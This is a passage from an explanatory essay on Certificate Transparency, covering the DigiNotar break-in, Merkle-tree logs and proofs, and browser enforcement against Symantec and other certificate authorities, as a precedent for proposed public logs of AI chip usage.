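# Certificate Transparency as a precedent for public AI chip usage logs

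## Web certificates, public logs and the idea of logging AI chip use

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Anyone can read the logs, and their design lets readers notice if an operator deletes or alters an old entry. Google engineers developed CT after DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, was hacked in 2011, and all the major browsers now support it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed keeping records of how much AI chips compute, for how long and on which models. The two cases are similar in that organisations do work that matters to many outsiders but that those outsiders cannot see, and a public log is one way to make it visible.

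### What a browser checks

Suppose a customer types her bank's address into a browser. To set up an encrypted connection, the browser needs the bank's public key, a long number that anyone may know and that works only with a private key the bank keeps secret. Encryption does not help if the key belongs to someone else. Whoever controls the network she is using, such as a café's Wi-Fi or a national telephone network, can carry out a man-in-the-middle attack by answering in the bank's place, sending their own key, and reading all the traffic while passing it on to the real bank.

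A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signatures browsers accept. Before signing, the CA must check that the applicant controls the domain name, often by sending a code to an administrative email address at that domain. People who don't control the domain can sometimes pass this check. In January 2015, a man in Finland registered the mailbox name "hostmaster" at Microsoft's Finnish mail service and used it to obtain a certificate for live.fi, a domain he did not own.

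The browser in turn needs some reason to trust the CA. Each browser or operating system relies on a root store, the list of CAs that it trusts. Google's Chrome Root Program describes its own list as holding CAs that have demonstrated why continued trust in them is justified, and it keeps them under review. The CAs on the list, called root CAs, also sign certificates for intermediate CAs, which then sign the certificates of websites. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, a formal analysis of the whole system, reduces the browser's task to four conditions:

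1. A trusted root CA has approved the intermediate CA that issued the certificate.
2. The root CA's signature on the intermediate CA's certificate is valid.
3. The intermediate CA's signature on the website's certificate is valid.
4. The certificate has not expired.

If these conditions hold and the name in the certificate matches the address, the page loads. Otherwise the user gets a warning or an error page.

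Those conditions do not tie a website to one particular CA. In his 2014 article *Certificate Transparency*, Ben Laurie, one of the system's designers, complained that the web had come to trust several hundred CAs, any of which could vouch for any domain name. The number depends on whose list one uses and whether one counts certificates or organisations. In August 2020 Firefox trusted 147 root certificates belonging to 52 organisations, and Windows trusted 255 belonging to 101. Buying a certificate from a careful CA does not protect a bank from careless ones, because an attacker needs only one trusted CA to make a mistake. Treitz therefore calls every root CA a single point of failure. Before CT, the bank might never have learned of the mistake, since an attacker shows a fraudulent certificate only to the victims.

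### Hashes, signatures and commitments

CT and the proposals for chip records draw on the same small stock of cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 64 characters. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The same input always produces the same fingerprint, and it is infeasible to find different data with that fingerprint. Someone who has kept only the hash of a file can therefore check years later whether a copy is identical to the original.

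A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a key. A CA takes the statement "key K belongs to bank.example" and uses its private key to compute a signature on it, which anyone can check with the CA's public key. Treitz writes the rule in one line:

verify(sign(m, sk), m, pk(sk)) = true

Here m is the message, sk is the signer's secret key and pk(sk) is the matching public key. Changing bank.example to bunk.example makes the check fail. A signature shows who made a statement, but not whether the statement is true. A CA that has been deceived produces a valid signature on a false certificate, and a data-center operator could just as easily sign a false count of hours.

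A commitment is a published hash that fixes a secret record now so that others can check it later. In a sealed auction, for example, a bidder could write "I bid 4,200 euros", add a long random number, and publish only the hash of the two together. The random number stops her rivals from working out the bid by hashing every plausible amount until one matches. When the auction closes, she reveals the text and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that she hasn't changed her bid. A data center could commit to a month of internal records in the same way, which would keep them private but stop it from rewriting them undetected once an inspector asks. However, the hash can't show whether the operator left machines out of the records.

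A Certificate Transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value depends on every entry beneath it. The log's operator signs the top value, so if an old entry is later changed, the new top value won't match the signed one.

### Detection as against prevention

CT logs help people find misissued certificates, meaning those issued without the domain owner's permission or against the rules for CAs, much as a bank statement helps an account holder notice a payment she never made. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) states that the logs let interested parties, above all the owners of the names in the certificates, detect misissuance but do not themselves prevent it. No browser appears to have adopted this second version of the protocol yet. The protocol does not cover what an owner does after finding a misissued certificate.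 She can press the CA to revoke it, or ask the maintainers of root stores to drop the CA.

Certificate Transparency settles for detecting bad certificates for two reasons. Laurie argued in 2014 that nobody knows how to build a completely foolproof system, so some CA will always fall to an attack however hard it tries. The second reason is that a log does not verify that a certificate is correct, and could hardly do so, because usually only the domain owner knows whether she asked for it. Publishing the certificate lets her check. Treitz makes a similar point about monitors, the parties that read every log entry looking for ones that should not exist. A monitor can alert a domain owner to a new certificate, but it takes the owner's knowledge to tell whether the certificate is rogue.

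Detection through public logs has three weaknesses. A log typically has up to 24 hours to publish a certificate it has accepted, and an attack may be over by then. Detection also depends on people watching the logs, and Laurie warned that if logs grew too large for anyone to watch, they might as well not exist. Finally, logs can't expose a certificate that was never entered in them. Laurie's remedy was for browsers to refuse to connect to any site whose certificate is not logged, so that an attacker's certificate would have to be public to work.

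The claim needs a qualification, because a log operator might collude with the attacker. Treitz tests whether CT provides accountability, which means identifying every party responsible for a wrong without blaming anyone innocent. Basic CT was found to do this only if the log operator is honest.

Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism behind certificate logs could log any binary data, given a criterion for which entries to accept. Certificate logs require a chain of signatures that ends at a CA the log recognises, which keeps out floods of junk entries. A log of chip use would need its own criterion, which would depend on what the chips can record.

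### AI chips and usage records

An AI chip is a data-center processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for high-end data-center hardware aimed at AI work, not chips for gaming computers. Developers link thousands of AI chips into clusters to train a large model. Would-be regulators like chips as a point of control because they are physical objects that can be counted, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to trace. Another reason is that a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making chips.

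A usage record is a signed entry about what an AI chip did in a given period. An invented one might state that a certain chip performed 2 × 10²⁰ operations in the first week of March, was active for 150 hours, held model weights with a particular hash at noon on the fourth, and stood in a data center in Oregon. (The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training; whoever has them has the model.)

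The number of operations, added up over many chips and weeks, indicates the size of a training run. The United States used this measure in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, which required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full capacity, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. At the rate in the invented entry, 10²⁶ operations would take half a million chip-weeks, such as 50,000 chips running for ten weeks. A developer slightly over the threshold could appear to be under it by leaving some of those entries out.

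An operation count alone also does not distinguish training from running finished models, which accounts for most AI computing according to Sastry and colleagues. A hash of the weights is more specific, because an inspector who later obtains a model can check whether the chip held exactly those weights. But training keeps changing the weights, and any change produces an unrelated hash, so a match identifies only one snapshot of a model and not its earlier or later versions. Records of active hours can show that a cluster was in use when its owner described it as idle, and chip location is mainly useful for enforcing export controls.

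The owner of the chips has the strongest motive to misreport these figures, which is a reason to have the hardware sign them. In a technique called attestation, a chip produces a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for such hardware, describes a device with a built-in key pair and a certificate from its manufacturer. The device signs its claims, and a verifier checks them against a policy to decide whether to grant privileges. The group adds that attestations do nothing for security if the verifier only files them where nobody looks.

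Attesting to a chip's identity and software does not measure how the chip is used. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current commercial GPUs, which include the H100, lack any trustworthy or tamper-evident way to monitor how their owners use them. A log built on today's chips would therefore need figures from another source or the owner's unverified reports.

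### Who wants the records

Regulators want records of AI chip use because they otherwise learn of large training runs late. Sastry and colleagues write that before the 2023 executive order, only the companies knew the details of their most advanced training runs, and the US government typically heard of a new model when the public did. Export-control agencies want to know where chips end up. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and it has since revised the rules. Sastry and colleagues reported serious doubts about whether the controls were well targeted and enforced.

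Rival states would demand the most from a log of AI chip use. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya sketches equipment that owners could add to existing data centers under an agreement resembling arms control. One state, the prover, shows that it is complying, and the other, the verifier, checks. Neither can send police into the other's buildings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of computing for this kind of verifier, but places undeclared chips outside its scope. It therefore can't establish completeness, the property that everything that should be in the log is in it, however carefully the declared chips are monitored.

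The idea of such an agreement gained some prominent backers in the summer of 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in late July, argued that companies and countries are each under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy listed 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies as signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported a slightly higher count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter doesn't mention chips or logs, but its request is relevant to both because a company or state that agrees to slow down will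 want evidence that the others are doing so, and records of chip use are one possible source.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public log of AI chip use, only proposals for recording it, and most of those would share the records confidentially. This is understandable, because a website already gives its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it reveals little, while a usage record may reveal to competitors what a company is training and when. No one seems to have argued at length from Certificate Transparency (CT) to a public chip log, so the comparison has to start from the two systems themselves. It depends on three questions.

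1. What does an owner lose by leaving something out of the log? A website with an unlogged certificate can lose its visitors, because browsers may refuse to connect. An unlogged chip computes exactly as well as a logged one.
2. Who reads the log? A bank can recognise a certificate for its own name that it never requested. It is much less clear who would look at an entry about a stranger's chip and know that it was wrong.
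3. Who can act on what the readers find? The companies behind the browsers can strike a CA from their root stores, and its certificates then stop working for their users. A chip already installed in a data center needs nobody's continuing approval to run, unless its makers or a government arrange matters otherwise.

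## 2011 to 2013: the DigiNotar break-in and the design of a public log

### The break-in

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a private venture of Dutch notaries. By 2011 browsers worldwide accepted its website certificates, and it also issued certificates for the Dutch government's online services. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) investigated the break-in for the security company Fox-IT, using about 400 disk images. They reported in *Black Tulip* that an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the servers that signed certificates on 1 July. Those servers had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder relayed commands to them through other DigiNotar machines. The intruder produced the first forged certificate on 10 July and had produced more than 280 by the end of that day. Nobody at DigiNotar had approved these certificates, but browsers accepted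 them because their signatures were genuine.

DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records, but the test was not working until 19 July. When it ran again, staff saw the mismatch, revoked the forged certificates they could identify and hired a security firm. On 20 July the intruder issued another 124. By the end of July the company still believed it had contained the problem. It did not promptly tell its customers or the Dutch authorities, which is the first complaint in *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

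Hoogstraaten and colleagues eventually identified 531 forged certificates in 53 names. Twenty-six were for *.google.com, 25 for www.cia.gov, 22 for *.skype.com and 18 for twitter.com, and 187 carried the names of other CAs, such as Thawte and VeriSign. The true total may be higher, because DigiNotar's servers did not record serial numbers when they issued certificates, and the investigators could recognise a forgery only by its conspicuous name. The servers' activity logs were of little help. They were stored on the same machines that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with them, so a lack of suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing had happened.

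Most of the damage came from one of the certificates for *.google.com, which the asterisk made valid for every Google subdomain, including Gmail's. DigiNotar had not revoked it, since the only trace of it was a serial number in a deleted file. On 4 August somebody began using it for a large-scale man-in-the-middle attack, probably by feeding false addresses to the servers that translate domain names. The investigators could measure the attack because many browsers check with the CA whether a certificate is still good. DigiNotar's server had no record of this certificate, but it returned "good" by default in such cases. It did so 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the others that the investigators sampled came from proxies and similar relays. The attacker could have read the victims' passwords and mail, though the number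 of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims.

Chrome exposed the attack because Google had built into it a list of the keys to expect on Google's own sites, a technique called pinning. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that Chrome would not open the site. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the following evening, 25 days after the large-scale attack began. In early September the Dutch government and most browser makers withdrew their trust in the company, and on 20 September a court declared it bankrupt. The withdrawal of trust also hurt DigiNotar's honest customers. According to Laurie, the loss of a DigiNotar root that the Dutch government relied on stopped people from buying and selling cars, clearing customs electronically and buying electricity on the international market.

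### Pins, notaries and domain records

Pinning worked for Google because the company both ran the websites and wrote the browser, but Laurie explains that it does not extend easily to everyone else. If a bank pins its key for a year and then loses the key in a disk failure, it can't just announce a new pin, because an attacker could do the same. Its site stays unreachable until the old pin expires. A pin that lasts only a few days avoids this problem but gives little protection. In 2014 the owner of a site whose pin was built into Chrome had to contact the Chrome team to change it. That process would be unworkable for millions of sites, and it would make Google the judge of which key belongs to whom.

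Convergence and an earlier project, Perspectives, relied instead on notaries, servers that scan the web from several places and record the certificates they find. A browser that meets an unfamiliar certificate can check whether a notary has a record of it. This might have helped with DigiNotar, since notaries elsewhere would have had no record of a Google certificate that turned up only in Iran. But a notary also has no record of a legitimate certificate that a site renewed this morning. The browser has to wait for the notary's reply before it loads the page, and in Google's experience such lookups are slow and sometimes fail. An attacker could also use a forged certificate widely enough to get it into the notaries' records. Google ran its own notary for a while and dropped it after starting work on CT.

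Other proposals used the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. With DANE, a site's owner publishes the correct certificate or CA in the directory, and the browser checks it there. Laurie objected that at least 4% of browsers could not fetch the signed directory records DANE needs, and that the companies that run the directory had a worse security record than CAs. In a related scheme, CAA, the owner lists the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain, and CAs check the list before issuing one. CAA would not have stopped the DigiNotar intruder, who had no reason to check the list.

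Laurie was arguing for his own system, and he judged its rivals by what Chrome needed. A remedy had to allow gradual adoption, work for every site, add almost no delay, create no new party that everyone must trust, and require no decisions from users. He claimed that CT met all five conditions. The claim that nobody would have to trust the logs proved the hardest to defend.

### Building the tree

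DigiNotar had no record of its certificates that outsiders could read and that an intruder could not edit undetected. In June 2013, Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, all then at Google, published a design for such a record as RFC 6962, one of the numbered documents that set out how internet protocols work. Laurie's September 2012 draft already contained the main proofs. In December 2021, Laurie and colleagues replaced RFC 6962 with RFC 9162, version 2.0 of the protocol, which keeps the same tree.

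A log is a list of certificates in the order its operator added them. The operator uses the hash function SHA-256 to reduce the list to a single 32-byte value. In the two rules below, H is SHA-256 and ‖ means joining strings end to end.

- Leaf hash: H(0x00 ‖ entry)
- Node hash: H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The operator hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value, the root hash, is left. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total. Seven entries therefore split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. Since the number of entries determines the shape of the tree, any two people with the same list will compute the same root hash.

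The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 ensure that the same bytes have different hashes as an entry and as a node. Without them, the hash above two leaves would be H(left ‖ right), and a dishonest operator could present the 64 bytes left ‖ right as an entry with the same hash. One root could then stand for two different lists.

This is the tree for the seven entries d0 to d6, the example that Laurie and his co-authors use in RFC 6962.

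```
                   root
            k                 l
        g       h         i       j
      a   b   c   d     e   f     |
     d0  d1  d2  d3    d4  d5    d6
```

The letters a to f are the leaf hashes of d0 to d5, so the single letter d is the leaf hash of entry d3. The leaf hash of d6 is j, which has no partner on the bottom row and so enters the tree one level up. The other values follow from the node rule:

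- g = H(0x01 ‖ a ‖ b), h = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d), i = H(0x01 ‖ e ‖ f)
- k = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h), l = H(0x01 ‖ i ‖ j)
- root = H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)

If anyone changes a character in d1, then b changes, and with it g, k and the root.

After adding entries, the operator signs the root hash together with the number of entries and the time. The result is called a signed tree head, or a checkpoint in newer logs. Even if no new certificates arrive, the operator must keep signing the old root with a new time, so that readers can distinguish a log with no new entries from one whose operator is withholding updates. In version 2.0, Laurie and colleagues also limit how often an operator may sign, because an operator could track a reader by giving that reader a unique tree head.

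### Short proofs

Anyone who downloads the whole log can rebuild the tree and compare its root with the signed one, which is how monitors normally check the log. A browser can't download a whole log to check one certificate, so the operator supplies short proofs for readers who hold only part of the data.

An inclusion proof is the few hashes needed to show that a given entry is in the log. For d3, the operator supplies c, g and l. The reader hashes the certificate to get d, then combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the root. If the computed root matches the one in the signed tree head, d3 is in the log, because getting the same root from other hashes would require breaking SHA-256. The operator chooses the hashes by following the tree down from the root to the entry and, at each fork, taking the hash of the branch that does not contain the entry.

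A consistency proof is a short list of hashes showing that a log has only added entries since an earlier version. Suppose a reader kept the tree head from when the log had three entries, and it now has seven. The old root was H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ c), because d2 had no partner yet. The operator supplies c, d, g and l. The reader combines g with c and checks the result against the old root. She then combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the new root. The same g and c produce both roots, so the first three entries are the same in both trees. If the operator had altered d1 since then, no single value of g would produce both roots.

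The table lists every inclusion proof for the seven-entry log, and consistency proofs for three earlier sizes.

| What the reader wants to check | Hashes the operator supplies |
|---|---|
| d0 is in the log | b, h, l |
| d1 is in the log | a, h, l |
| d2 is in the log | d, g, l |
| d3 is in the log | c, g, l |
| d4 is in the log | f, j, k |
| d5 is in the log | e, j, k |
| d6 is in the log | i, k |
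| The log of 7 extends the log of 3 | c, d, g, l |
| The log of 7 extends the log of 4 | l |
| The log of 7 extends the log of 6 | i, j, k |

The proof for an old log of four entries contains only l, because the reader already has the old root, k, and needs nothing else to compute the new root.

The proofs save little in a log of seven entries, but they grow very slowly as a log gets larger. Doubling the size of a log adds one level to the tree, and so one hash to the longest inclusion proof. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so an inclusion proof in a log of a billion certificates needs at most 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof can need 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. A list of all billion leaf hashes would take up 32 gigabytes.

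### One certificate from the CA to the browser

Laurie and his co-authors wanted the browser to receive evidence of logging along with the certificate, so that it would not have to contact another server. It was easiest to put the evidence inside the certificate, because websites could then keep using their existing software. But the log would then have to sign before the certificate was finished, since its signature would be part of the certificate.

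RFC 6962 solves the problem with a precertificate, a draft that the CA signs and submits to a log before it issues the real certificate. When a bank orders a certificate for bank.example, the steps are as follows:

1. The CA checks that the bank controls the domain and writes out the contents of the certificate. It adds a marker called a poison extension, which makes browsers reject the draft if anyone tries to use it, and signs the result.
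2. The CA sends this precertificate to one or more logs, along with the certificates that link it to a root CA.
3. The log's software checks that the signatures lead back to a root on its list. It stores the whole chain, so that a CA can't escape blame by submitting part of it.
4. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), its signed receipt for the certificate. The signature covers the time and the contents of the certificate, without the poison extension.
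5. The CA removes the poison extension, inserts the SCTs, signs the finished certificate and delivers it to the bank.
6. When a customer connects, her browser takes the SCTs out again to recover the contents that the log signed. It checks each signature with the log's public key and rejects any SCT dated in the future.
7. Within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay, the operator adds the entry to the tree and signs a new tree head. Monitors download the entry, and the bank can see whether it is a certificate it asked for.

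A CA's signature on a precertificate counts as a binding statement that it intends to issue the certificate. Misissuing a precertificate is therefore as serious as misissuing a certificate, even if the CA never issues the final version. Laurie and colleagues kept this rule in version 2.0 but moved precertificates to a different file format. In the old format, a precertificate and its final certificate shared a serial number, although the rules for certificates require each number to be unique. The new format avoided this conflict and made the poison extension unnecessary.

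A website can also send SCTs separately while setting up the connection. This lets it submit its own certificate to a log without help from the CA, and replace the SCTs if browsers stop accepting one of the logs. This method requires newer server software, whereas SCTs inside the certificate work with almost any server.

### A receipt in place of a proof

An SCT records a log's promise to add a certificate, but does not prove that the certificate is already there. Laurie writes that the designers first meant to put an inclusion proof in every certificate. However, a log that must always be available needs copies in several places, and all of them have to agree on the order of entries before the operator can compute a new root. That is usually quick, but after a network failure it might take hours or even days. The CA could not issue the certificate until it was done, and CAs refused to accept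 such delays.

Signing an SCT takes less than a millisecond. The operator has to store the certificate safely first, since losing it would break the promise to log it, but can settle the order of entries across the log's copies later, within the maximum merge delay. People who monitor the log want this limit to be short, because an operator helping an attacker will wait as long as the rules allow. Operators want enough time to repair a fault. In 2014 Laurie expected the limit to be between a few hours and a couple of days.

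The first drawback of this compromise is that a browser can accept a certificate before anyone else can see it. In 2013 Laurie and his co-authors put this period at one merge delay at most. In version 2.0, Laurie and colleagues doubled the figure, because an operator may hand out a tree head that is itself up to one merge delay old. With the typical merge delay of 24 hours, a log that accepts a certificate at noon on Monday must add it to the tree by noon on Tuesday, but until noon on Wednesday the operator may still give readers a tree head from just before it was added.

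DigiNotar's forged Google certificate dates from 10 July, and the large-scale attack began on 4 August. If browsers had required SCTs at the time, the certificate would have been public by 12 July even with a two-day publication delay, more than three weeks before most victims encountered it. Google would still have had to notice it and get it revoked. An attack lasting a single day could still have ended before the certificate appeared in the log.

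The compromise also leaves browsers exposed to an operator who signs an SCT and never adds the certificate. The signature is valid, so the browser loads the page. To catch the operator, someone has to use the SCT to request an inclusion proof after the merge delay. If the operator can't produce one, the SCT is signed evidence that the operator promised to add the certificate and didn't. But a request from the browser reveals to the operator which site its user has visited. Laurie and his co-authors suggested asking a trusted third party instead, or requesting proofs for a batch of certificates from around the same time. In version 2.0, websites should send the inclusion proof with the SCT, but browser makers decide what evidence to require. As long as browsers accept an SCT alone, an attacker can leave the proof out.

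A simpler defence is to require SCTs from several logs, so that an attacker needs help from a CA and every one of those logs. In 2014 Laurie had in mind two logs for short-lived certificates and up to five for those valid for more than 39 months. More SCTs also keep a certificate working if browsers stop trusting one of the logs, but each SCT adds a signature to every new connection. A recent draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the RFCs, describes two or more SCTs per certificate as a common requirement.

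### What the hashes guarantee

If a reader holds two tree heads from the same log and a valid consistency proof between them, every entry in the older tree is also in the newer one, unaltered and in the same position. The operator can't delete a certificate or change its date without the proof failing. If the operator signs two contradictory tree heads, the pair is evidence that anyone can check, and the operator can't deny having signed them.

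This guarantee holds only if readers compare the tree heads they receive, since an operator could show one history to browsers and another to domain owners. In 2013 Laurie and his co-authors described the logs as "untrusted" and expected readers to catch such split views by exchanging tree heads, but left the method for a later document. Eight years later Laurie and colleagues still had no agreed method and wrote that each log therefore had to count as a trusted third party, which was a step back by the standard of Laurie's own five conditions.

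The hashes, like signatures, don't show whether an entry is true. The DigiNotar forgeries would have met every condition for entry to a log, because their signatures led back to a root that browsers accepted. In a log of seven entries, three hashes would have been enough to prove that one of the forgeries was included. A false usage record from an AI chip could likewise be accepted and proved to be in the log.

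The consistency proof between an old tree and a new one still succeeds when a certificate was never submitted, because the certificate is missing from both. The log lists entries in order of arrival, so a bank that wants to check that the log has no certificate in its name must read every entry or pay someone who does. Laurie and Kasper later devised a sparse Merkle tree, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible positions, nearly all of them empty. If every name has a fixed position in such a tree, a short proof can show that the position for bank.example is empty. But that proof covers only the log, and a CA may have signed a certificate that it never submitted.

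A valid signed certificate timestamp (SCT) means that the domain owner will have some time to notice the certificate, but it doesn't guarantee that she will check the log.

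## From 2013: how browsers made logging compulsory

When RFC 6962 appeared in June 2013, no CA had to use the logs it described. Logging took engineering work and exposed a CA's mistakes to everyone, while the benefit went to domain owners, most of whom were not the CA's customers. Browser makers could make CAs log by rejecting unlogged certificates, as Laurie proposed. But a browser that did so in 2013 would have rejected nearly every encrypted site, and its users would have moved to another browser. Google therefore introduced the requirement in stages, beginning with a small class of certificates and a mild penalty.

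### Symantec's test certificates

Before issuing an extended-validation (EV) certificate, a CA checks the legal identity of the organisation behind a website as well as its control of the domain name. Browsers used to show the organisation's name in green beside the address of a site with an EV certificate. Chrome began requiring logging for EV certificates in 2015, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*. A site whose EV certificate broke the rule still loaded, but without the green name. The name was much of what EV customers paid for, so CAs had a commercial reason to log.

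Within the year, the rule exposed misissuance by one of the largest CAs. In September 2015 Google found in the logs an EV precertificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a Symantec brand, had issued it. Symantec blamed internal testing. After an inquiry, it reported that its staff had issued 23 test certificates in the names of five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera, without the domain owners' knowledge.

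Google did not believe that this was all. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google's engineers found more suspect certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". On 6 October they sent the results to the operators of other root stores, who could check them independently. Symantec ran a second audit and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

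The danger was smaller than those numbers suggest. A certificate for an unregistered domain can't be used to impersonate an existing site, and nobody showed that an attacker had obtained any of the certificates. Sleevi was alarmed that Symantec could not work out the extent of the problem even after a warning and an audit. The logs could not show its full extent either, because CAs had to log only their EV certificates. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and warned that Chrome might show errors for any that did not comply. It also demanded an outside audit, partly to test Symantec's claim that its testing tool had never exposed private keys to employees.

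Wider logging gave outsiders more certificates to examine. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate-monitoring company, reported more than 100 further Symantec certificates that appeared improper, including some for example.com. The inquiry spread to partner companies that checked applicants on Symantec's behalf. In March Google's engineers said that at least 30,000 certificates were in question. Symantec replied that only 127 were misissued. Google was counting certificates that relied on checks it no longer trusted, whether or not anyone had shown a particular certificate to be wrong.

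In September 2017 Google published its final timetable for removing trust:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | New certificates under Symantec's brands had to come from another CA's infrastructure |
| April 2018 (Chrome 66) | Chrome refused Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
| October 2018 (Chrome 70) | Chrome refused all remaining certificates from Symantec's old infrastructure |

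Chrome first refused the certificates that Symantec had issued before it was required to log all of them, because outsiders had had the least chance to examine these. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a rival CA, before the first refusals took effect. Symantec's customers had about a year to replace their certificates, whereas DigiNotar's had days. Chrome's decision mattered for the system's credibility because a CA with enough customers might otherwise have assumed that no browser would drop it.

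### A rule for every CA

Chrome extended the logging requirement to all publicly trusted CAs in 2018. According to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* (2018), a notice for US government agencies, the rule covered certificates issued after 30 April, and Chrome began enforcing it with version 68 on 24 July. Older certificates kept working until they expired. The notice warned agencies that staff would see connection errors on intranet sites that did not comply.

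Apple introduced its own requirement later in 2018. The current version also protects apps that use Apple's system software to set up encrypted connections. Firefox followed much later, requiring SCTs on desktop from version 135, released on 4 February 2025, and on Android from 11 November of that year. It requires SCTs from two different log operators if a certificate is valid for up to 180 days, and three SCTs if it is valid for longer.

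Under these rules, a CA could still issue an unlogged certificate, but the certificate would be useless in certain browsers. Until 2026, DigiCert let customers opt out of logging. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* (2026) explains that some did so because a certificate contains the site's name, and a company may not want the public to read the names of its internal systems or unannounced products.

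Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) made logging the CA's duty. From 15 June 2026, a CA whose certificates lead back to a root in Chrome's store must enter every website precertificate in at least one log that Chrome recognises before issuing the corresponding certificate. The policy recommends, but does not require, logging the finished certificate within 24 hours. Some CAs' notices to customers do not make this distinction clear, but it rarely matters because a precertificate already reveals the name and the issuer. Read literally, though, the duty does not cover a certificate issued without a precertificate.

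DigiCert's *Logging public TLS SSL certificates in to public CT logs* records that the opt-out ended on 1 June, two weeks before the deadline. Companies that want secrecy can still buy a wildcard certificate, which puts *.example.com in the log but not the names of individual machines, or run a private CA and configure their own computers to trust it. A private CA's certificates don't need to be logged, but other people's browsers won't accept them.

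Before the new duty, a CA could issue an unlogged certificate for use with software that does not check for SCTs without breaking any Chrome rule. Now, a CA that makes a precertificate and does not log it before issuing the certificate breaks the policy and can lose its place in the root store, though someone has to discover the omission first.

### Penalties for sites, CAs and logs

Browsers enforce these rules by refusing a certificate, distrusting the CA that issued it, or no longer accepting receipts from a log.

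Chrome enforces the rule automatically, so nobody at Google has to notice an error or decide on a punishment. The browser shows an error page with the code ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED, and the site needs a new certificate. Honest CAs sometimes run into this through carelessness. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, a post on Ayer's blog (agwa.name), lists sixteen CAs that had obtained SCTs from logs that not every copy of Chrome recognised yet. Only five had fixed their systems by the time he published. One of the others, the Chinese CA SHECA, learned from a customer that older versions of Chrome were raising alerts. It reported in *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (2025), a public discussion thread, that it had changed its choice of logs and reissued certificates for some of the affected customers.

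Browser makers have to decide to distrust a CA, and doing so hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. They can limit the harm by accepting the CA's existing certificates until they expire and refusing only new ones. But the CA writes the issue date in each certificate, and may lie about it. WoSign, a Chinese CA, backdated certificates to get around a ban on an obsolete hash function. Mozilla acted against it in October 2016 and Chrome the following March, according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates*.

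Certificate Transparency provides a more reliable way to date certificates, because a log operator dates and signs each SCT. A CA would need a log operator's help to backdate a certificate. Chrome can now attach a cut-off called SCTNotAfter to any root in its store. If a certificate's earliest SCT is from before the cut-off, Chrome accepts the certificate until it expires; otherwise, Chrome refuses it. Google also uses the logs to see when the last of the old certificates has expired, then deletes the root.

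Google used this method against Entrust, a long-established CA, in 2024. Google's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* presents it as a way to minimise disruption for existing customers, and companies can override the block on their own machines. In 2025 Google did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off of 31 July. Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* cites patterns of conduct that amounted to a loss of integrity. Neither announcement depended on proof that an attacker had used a forged certificate, because a CA can lose Chrome's trust for handling its own errors badly.

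A log operator also depends on the browsers. If Chrome stops accepting a log's new receipts, CAs have no reason to submit certificates to it. Mozilla recognises the logs on the list kept by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and tells operators to apply through Google. Google's decision to admit a log therefore normally applies to Firefox too.

### Why an unlogged certificate is worthless

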